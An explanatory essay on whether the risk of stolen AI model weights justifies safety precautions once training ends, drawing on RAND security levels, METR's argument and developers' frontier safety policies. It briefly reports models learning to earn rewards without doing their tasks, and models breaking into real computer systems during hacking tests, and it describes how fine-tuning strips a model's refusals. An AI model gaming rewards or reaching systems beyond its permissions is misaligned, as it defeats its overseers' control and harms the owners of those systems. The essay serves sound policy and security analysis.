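# Whether the Risk of Stolen Model Weights Justifies Release-Level Precaution When Training Ends

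## What can be stolen, by whom, and what precaution at release normally involves

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as files containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through their own servers. They do much of their safety testing, and decide whether to go ahead, shortly before they open that access to outsiders. But the files exist well before then and can be stolen at any point after training. This raises the question of whether developers should take the precautions they usually reserve for release as soon as training ends.

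### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces a model's weights. A model consists of layers of small processing units, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two of them. During training, an algorithm gives the model examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no training yet in how to behave.

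Training software periodically saves copies of the weights so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. Early checkpoints perform poorly, but a late one can be nearly as good as the finished model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss model on a near-final checkpoint with abilities similar to those of the version the company then released.

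After pretraining, developers post-train the base model. They train it further on selected examples, reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model does what they want. Post-training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage. "The end of training" is therefore somewhat ambiguous, because it could mean the end of either stage. A base model at the end of pretraining may be much less capable than the final product, but it has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so a thief would have no refusals to remove.

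Developers then build a system around the model, with a chat interface, connections to other software, and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. They may use it inside the company before any outsider sees it, or without ever releasing it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) listed five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights. Three of them involve no release, namely training, research on the trained model, and internal use. The other two are public access through the developer's servers and installation on another organisation's premises.

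A company can release a model to different degrees. It can offer the model only through its own app, let outside programmers send requests to it, or let customers fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes) while the weights stay on the company's machines. These are all forms of hosted release. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. RAND points out that guarding any particular copy has no value from then on. Theft therefore matters from the first checkpoint worth stealing until an equivalent model is openly available.

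### What a thief gets

A thief who has a model's weights needs very little else to use it. RAND listed two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

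The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, though it can then improve one model after another. A stolen weight file, by contrast, works immediately. Weights are also easier to guard because they are files in known places, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

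Someone who steals a model's weights is in a position much closer to that of someone who downloads an open-weight model than to that of a paying customer. Unlike a customer, the thief can use the model without the developer's filters or an account that the developer can monitor and close. The weights do include the model's trained refusals, but these are easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples for such training, because the model can supply them itself when prompted.

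A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, but it cannot fix a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights, because copies survive on private machines after hosting sites take them down. The developer cannot recall stolen weights either, because the thief holds a private copy.

Theft of a closed model is in some ways worse than an open release. Bengio and colleagues write that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. A developer planning an open release can also take precautions during training. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training its hosted model o4-mini. The benefit is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss no weaker at biology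 than its general ability would predict, while Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out hazardous material was among the most durable protections available. A developer that never meant to publish a model has less reason to take such precautions. It may also keep versions that are more dangerous than its product. OpenAI had a "helpful-only" version of o3 for testing, and anyone who stole a version like that would not need to remove refusals first.

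The comparison between theft and open release has limits. An open release reaches everybody, while a stolen copy may stay with one actor, who needs hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues argue that for the largest open models the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing power and skill, and this should apply equally to stolen models. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. This offers some reassurance if the thief is a criminal gang, but very little if it is a state that owns its data centres.

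Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a stolen copy and post the result, which ordinary users can then run without doing the difficult work themselves. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A theft that ends with the weights posted publicly amounts to an open-weight release without any preparation. If the thief keeps the copy secret, the harm depends on who the thief is, and the public misses the benefits that Tse and colleagues credit to open release, such as outside scrutiny and better tools for defenders.

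### Attackers and security levels

Much depends on who the thief is, and most of the debate uses RAND's categories to specify this. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each can stop. The figures below come from the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them. Each budget is an upper limit.

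| Attacker class | Staff, time and budget for one operation | Who this includes | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
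| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
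| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these |

An OC4 attacker has ten times the staff and budget of an OC3 attacker, along with capabilities that money alone does not buy, such as the power to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 attacks a year. RAND deliberately used weaker wording for SL5 than for the other levels because it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

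RAND places insiders alongside syndicates in the middle of the scale because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though a single unhappy researcher has a far smaller budget than a syndicate. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to stopping this class of attacker, which amounts to a promise of SL3. Others have made no public promise.

The scale measures protection, but RAND was explicit that the levels do not in themselves imply what security outcome is required. Someone has to judge separately how much protection a given model needs, based on what it could do in the wrong hands.

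### Two kinds of precaution

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but the harm may come before conclusive data does. One way to handle this is to agree in advance on a precautionary trigger, an event that makes protective steps due whether or not anyone can show that harm will follow. The usual trigger at present is release, which prompts testing, safeguards and a decision on whether to go ahead. The details of these steps depend heavily on the kind of release.

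The developer of a hosted model relies on checking who its customers are, restricting inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. Tse and colleagues point out that all three measures fail once the weights are public, because each requires the developer to control the channel between user and model. While the developer has that control, it can tolerate some mistakes because it can tighten a filter later or withdraw the model. A hosted model can therefore be acceptable at a level of ability that would be too dangerous in a downloadable one.

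A developer cannot take back an open-weight release, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what the developer does beforehand. The developer has to consider what the most capable hostile user could do with the weights, after any amount of tampering, for as long as the model remains useful. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test modified versions of the model and to set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than they would for a hosted model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a developer should not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

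OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows what such a test involves. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, and separately trained it on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall and, in biology, at most slightly ahead of the open models already available. These findings contributed to the decision to publish, but they cover only one model from August 2025. The same method can be used on stronger models,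 though a real attacker may find something the testers missed.

Developers can widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. For its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues offer this as a pattern for risky models. It depends on the weights remaining under the developer's control during the earlier stages.

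Using release as the trigger for precaution assumes that people will have only the access the developer gives them, which theft would make false. A developer may test a model as a hosted product, counting filters and account checks among its protections, and then lose the file to someone who faces neither. Many likely thieves probably resemble the adversary in OpenAI's exercise, who is rich and skilled but unable to train such a model alone. If theft is a serious prospect, the open-weight kind of test seems to be the relevant one even for a model its developer never intends to publish, and the developer would need to run it before the file is worth stealing or as soon as it is.

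The first question is whether the risk of theft is serious enough to justify release-level precaution when training ends, given the burden of testing, restricting or holding back a model that may never leave the developer's control. The second is what would make such early precaution unnecessary. If a developer could keep its weights from every attacker who matters, release would again be the first moment at which outsiders could get at the model, and precaution could wait until then. The answer should be in RAND's terms, as a security level for a given degree of danger.

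## The case for acting when training ends, or before it starts

### METR's argument

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks that release is too late a point at which to start taking precautions. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers test those products before selling them, which makes sense because most of the danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, and can do so while it is still inside the company. Employees might misuse it, the model might act on goals that nobody intended, or someone might steal it. The part of the argument that concerns theft runs roughly as follows:

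1. Whoever holds the weights of a powerful model puts outsiders at risk, because someone may steal the weights and use them to do harm.
2. Testing the model before release does little to prevent this.
3. Training is harder to reverse than other activities. If a developer stops hosting a model or using it internally, the risks from hosting or internal use end. If it stops training, it still has the weights, and someone can still steal them.
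4. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results.
5. Developers of powerful AI should therefore have to take precautions well before release.

METR recommends earlier testing, better forecasts of models' capabilities, security that is in place before those capabilities arrive, and more disclosure. It also considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It does not name the end of training as the moment to act, so a trigger at that point extends METR's argument and requires the further claim that possessing a model becomes dangerous at about that time.

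The risk created by possessing the weights depends on how likely theft is, which METR does not estimate. Its claim about testing is easier to assess and seems right. Tests, filters and account checks do not keep thieves out, so moving the whole release procedure forward by a few months would do little about theft on its own. But the developer can use tests to learn how dangerous the weights are, and so how well to guard them or whether to keep them at all. This is worth knowing early if the developer is willing to act on it.

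The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology holds up in one important way, because anyone who possesses something dangerous has a duty to take precautions. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus needs secure freezers even if it never plans to release the virus. But the laboratory usually knows which virus it has, while a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. METR also limits the comparison to AI that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. Most training runs don't produce such AI, so the comparison supports strict rules for only a few of the models that finish training.

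### Whether deletion undoes training

A developer can undo training by deleting every copy of the weights, which leaves nothing to steal. This works only if nobody has already taken a copy and the developer is willing to delete its own. METR does not discuss this objection to the claim that training is hard to reverse.

A developer may not know whether anyone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a breach that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did not notice for weeks. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors could send requests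 to the model but did not get its weights. Copying the weights would involve moving far more data, which ought to be easier to spot. Even so, a developer that deletes its copies of a model may be wrong to assume that no others exist.

Developers' unwillingness to discard a model is probably the larger obstacle, given what the most capable models cost to train. Developers do discard small amounts of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026, after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company then resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. Three days of training is a small loss compared with a whole model, though, and Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the checkpoint. Such checkpoints are also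 extra copies that someone could steal.

If a developer is ever going to delete a model, the best time is just after training. Fewer people have had access to it, and the developer has not yet built its work around the model or copied the weights to all the systems that will run it. This is a reason to decide at that point even if METR's claim about reversibility is too strong.

### Whether the end of training is the right moment

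The end of training may be an arbitrary point at which to begin release-level precautions. A thief who takes a near-final checkpoint a week early loses little, and both developers and thieves can add abilities afterwards with post-training. When training stops, nobody knows exactly what the model can do, because many of the tests come later.

Even tests may not show how capable a model is. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that two of the company's measures gave quite different impressions. He writes that Model 2 was only 1.5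 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a general index of capability, or about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how far it could substitute for the company's own researchers.

METR's recommendations suggest one reply, which is to test during training as well as after it, so that the assessment doesn't depend on a single point in time. However, a quick test of a checkpoint can understate what a determined thief could get out of it, and developers are unlikely to repeat an exercise as demanding as OpenAI's with gpt-oss for every checkpoint. It would be more practical to run quick tests often and thorough ones once the quick tests come close to a worrying result.

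Another reply is that developers can forecast a model's abilities before they train it. METR cites research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to factors such as the computing power used to train it. These forecasts can be wrong because progress is uneven. Mowshowitz describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of improvement, and a projection from the earlier models would probably have been too low.

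Developers can also put security for the weights in place before training starts, choosing protection to suit the most dangerous model the run might plausibly produce. This reply depends least on measurement, though the protection will sometimes be more than the model needed. It seems to be the best of the replies, but it changes the proposal. Precaution would begin before training, and the end of training would become the point for a fuller test and a decision about what to do with the weights. The objection is therefore a good one against treating the end of training as a strict threshold, but it doesn't support waiting for release.

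### What precaution at this point would consist of

A developer that took release-level precaution at the end of training would first test the model for dangerous abilities, before its staff started to use it. METR asks for this as a minimum before widespread internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern internal use, also recommends testing before that use begins, though it focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. For theft, the developer would need the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

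Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and an outside firm's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. A developer that wants to test earlier needs a secure environment in which to do so.

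Someone would then have to decide whether to keep the model in ordinary use, restrict it, or delete it, and record the reasons. Otherwise the developer keeps the weights by default. Restriction is a realistic option. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The same decision should cover old checkpoints, which are easy to forget and often have no further use.

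The developer would also keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. This addresses theft directly, which the tests do not, and it helps even if the model is more capable than the tests indicated. During 2026 Anthropic cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder to get a large file out.

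Finally, the developer would tell an outside body that the model exists and what it can do. METR wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models, because the public bears some of the risk. It concedes that secrecy gives a little protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of. A confidential notice to a government agency or an independent evaluator would keep most of that protection. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies could also benefit by trading information about internal models for access to energy and government help with security.

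Amodei has since proposed something close to this as law. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that companies should have to complete a risk assessment, including of security risks, each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. The first trigger comes before training ends and the second shortly after, and neither depends on release.

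### Mythos, Fable and Model 2

Anthropic's 2026 models show how much the choice of trigger can matter. The company was already training Mythos Preview in February, when it discarded the three days of work. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing the model, after a data leak had revealed its existence. A leaked draft announcement described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Before the company had announced anything, the leak had ended whatever protection secrecy gave the weights.

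Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, is dated 7 April. The company gave selected organisations access to the model but did not release it to the general public. In early April it also began a company-wide effort to harden its security because, it explains, its exposure was growing faster than its defences and Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

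So the weights, or at least advanced checkpoints, had existed for a month or more before this effort began, and for several months before most teams had finished. Nothing suggests that anyone stole them, and Anthropic already had security measures before April. But a trigger tied to release would have required the work at about the time the company started it, while a trigger at the start of training would have required it before February.

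*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. This kept the model from members of the public who might have misused it and gave the company time to work on safeguards, but the weights remained on Anthropic's computers. Delaying release can lengthen the time a model is exposed to theft before anything equivalent is openly available, so it is no substitute for guarding the weights.

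On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic describes the two as configurations of one newer model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sends certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights of Mythos 5, and would have no reason to send any question to Opus 4.8. An assessment of Fable 5 as a public product would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous its weights are.

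Model 2 is the clearest problem for a release trigger. Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July, so the model existed by then. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios reports that staff used both "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and The Next Web reports that it had not gone through the company's full set of pre-deployment tests.

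| Model | Weights existed by | First intended access for outsiders | When a release trigger would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | February 2026, as checkpoints | April 2026, for selected organisations | April 2026, or later if only general release counts |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (one set of weights) | June 2026 or earlier | 9 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026 or earlier | None planned | Never, unless Anthropic changes its plans |

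Anthropic did assess Model 2, because its periodic risk reports cover internal models as well as released ones. Regular reports can fill part of the gap, although this one was published a month after the period it covered. But the company also told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release. Requiring a full set of tests and a formal decision after every run would spend a lot of effort on models not worth stealing. A trigger at the end of training would therefore need a cut-off, such as applying only to models at least as capable as the best one the developer has already assessed.

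### Guarding the weights before training

If possessing the weights is the danger, the safest course is not to create them until the developer can guard them. METR comes close to this position when it says that developers should avoid building models that their protections cannot handle, and should prioritize securing existing weights over developing more powerful models. Requiring security before training is more demanding than requiring a test at the end, but it is simpler in some ways, because the start of a large training run is a definite event, no dangerous checkpoint exists yet, and the developer never has to decide whether to delete a model it has just paid to train.

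A developer that followed the rule strictly could not train a model dangerous enough to need SL5 until security improved. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024. A milder version of the rule would require only that the developer already have the level of protection it considers appropriate for the model it expects to get.

Anthropic has now done something like the milder version. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it then had. The delay was mainly to give the company time to improve both the model's alignment and "the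 security guarding its model weights". Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

This matters for the theft question because a leading developer has treated the security of future weights as a reason to delay creating them. Six weeks may be too short, though. The hardening that Anthropic began in early April took most teams until early summer, even with much of the company reassigned to it.

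Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle if its public claim were false. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but Anthropic has given some independent evaluators, including METR, access similar to that of its employees, and they may be able to check.

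People also disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on progress is tiny. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Most of the progress still happens because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland considers another of the company's measures more significant, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The group estimates that keeping this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

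How much the six weeks protect against theft depends on how much the security work achieves in that time, which an estimate of delayed capabilities does not measure. The six weeks could be very useful if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time as before.

The further a pause sets Anthropic back, the more the security work has to lower the chance of theft. Suppose a Chinese thief who stole Anthropic's newest model would gain the full lead of 6 to 12 months, and ignore any harm other than the loss of that lead. If the pause sets Anthropic back the whole six weeks, it breaks even only if the security work lowers the chance of theft by roughly 12 to 23 percentage points. If the real setback is 2 to 3 days, a reduction of between half a point and two points is enough. These numbers are crude,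 but they suggest that a pause of this kind could be worthwhile even with a fairly small improvement in security, if Lifland is right about the setback.

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though share prices move for many reasons.

### Preventing some training runs altogether

A voluntary delay binds only the company that adopts it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or use when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. ABC News quotes him as favouring blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own projects. He expects its decisions to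 be contentious, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid judgement calls.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, go further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* sets out what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI development. Because leaked weights are so hard to control, they suggest that authorities could prevent a dangerous model from being trained at all. Authorities would do this mainly by tracking where chips are, limiting how much computing power anyone may use for training, and monitoring large data centres.

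Barnett and colleagues also rate how close each measure is to being practical. They see no technological obstacle to setting limits on computing power or to monitoring and restricting its use at data centres, but they think security for model weights still needs significant effort. If they are right, it may be technically easier to stop a large training run than to protect the weights it produces.

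The political difficulties are much greater. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI. They reply that regulating dangerous AI after someone has built it would require far more invasive measures and might not work. Once dangerous models exist, stopping further training runs also does not protect their weights, and authorities would have to control who can run them.

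Preventing training is a drastic response to theft alone, because it gives up all the benefits of a model to avoid the chance that someone steals it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The plans that Barnett and colleagues discuss have wider aims, including avoiding loss of control over AI and war between rival states, and many of them depend on international agreement. Theft is a weaker reason for a ban in only one country. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, stopping an American training run would delay their access to an equivalent model by about that long.

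## The case for tying precaution to capability and security

Most models that finish training could do little harm if stolen, but a few could do a great deal. A rule triggered by the end of training or by release treats them all alike. The alternative is to require protection when a model has a given dangerous ability, or when its developer expects it to have one soon. The developer judges that protection by which attackers it would stop.

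METR, which argued against waiting for release, also introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by 2025.

The harm from a theft depends on both the model and the thief. Suppose one model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and another can do the work of a team of AI researchers. The weapons model is most useful to lone attackers and small groups, who would struggle to break into a well-run company. The research model is most useful to those with many chips, such as states, which are also the most capable thieves. So the research model needs stronger protection, even though both models' weights are created the same way.

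A capability rule would require strong protection for a dangerous checkpoint, even in the middle of a training run, and no extra precautions for exploratory models that are not worth stealing.

### Which attackers to stop

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs each dangerous ability with one of RAND's security levels. The company considers these levels the minimum that all leading developers should apply.

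| What the model can do | Recommended level | Why protection matters | Why not a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
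| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Misuse could do harm on a large scale | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could move faster towards more powerful models | The speed-up comes from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful AI, perhaps with no defence against it | Google DeepMind recommends SL4 despite substantial costs to innovation, but only if the whole field adopts it |

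Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It supplements SL2 with measures such as background checks and a security team on call around the clock, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The company adopted it in April 2026 for the three kinds of misuse in the table. All the levels refer to RAND's goals, and Google DeepMind does not promise to use the specific measures RAND listed.

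One weakness in the argument about weapons is that the people who would gain most from such a model don't have to steal it themselves. They may be bad at stealing, but a criminal group could take the weights and sell or post them. Level 2+ should help, since it is partly aimed at well-resourced criminals. It would do much less against a state, and a state's stolen copy might later leak.

The argument about hacking depends on how fast defenders can use similar models to find and fix flaws. Google DeepMind published this argument in April 2026, the same month Anthropic began hardening its security because Mythos Preview might attract well-resourced attackers. The two companies may differ less in practice than this suggests, because Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

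Once Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached one of these thresholds, it requires adequate security for the weights before it develops the model further. Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until outsiders get access. This division is sensible because a thief can steal a model that customers can't yet use.

However, the company commits to a full assessment only before a new model's first release to outsiders. It runs lighter checks on later versions after post-training, and it may assess a model earlier "as appropriate". A model it never meant to release might not get the full assessment. Release therefore still partly determines when the security measures are required.

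### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic calls its current safeguards ASL-3, a label from the company's own scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. It activated them when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones.

Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 are still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would lose their standing access to model weights. To get temporary access, they would have to give a reason, get another employee's approval and use a hardware key. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

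ASL-3's protection against theft originally left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the harm the company feared would require many people to have an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. RAND puts insiders in the OC3 class, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in this respect.

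The bigger change came in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. The table lists the parts of the current version, from July 2026, that are most relevant to theft.

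| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 or something stronger | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
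| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security, thorough logging of AI development, and risk reports with outside review | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic would base the recommended level on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so the requirement would fall if more of those attackers joined such a regime. The last row may matter soon, because Axios reports that in August 2026 the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to do AI research was accelerating.

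Anthropic maintains ASL-3 protection continuously, including before a model is released. But it has not promised any specific higher level of weight security for when its models become more dangerous. It reviews the risks in reports every three to six months. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It has set no such deadline for an internal model that is better at designing biological weapons, although that ability might attract a thief.

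### Halting development at OpenAI

OpenAI has the strictest written rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs both during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

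OpenAI does not specify which class of attacker its controls should stop. For the High level, it lists practices such as multi-factor authentication, strict access limits and outside audits. These could amount to quite different levels on RAND's scale, depending on how well the company carries them out. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

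In August 2026 OpenAI had to consider applying the Critical rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released, after tests over a few days showed large gains in the model's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

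OpenAI was already worried about its research environments. In an earlier hacking test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

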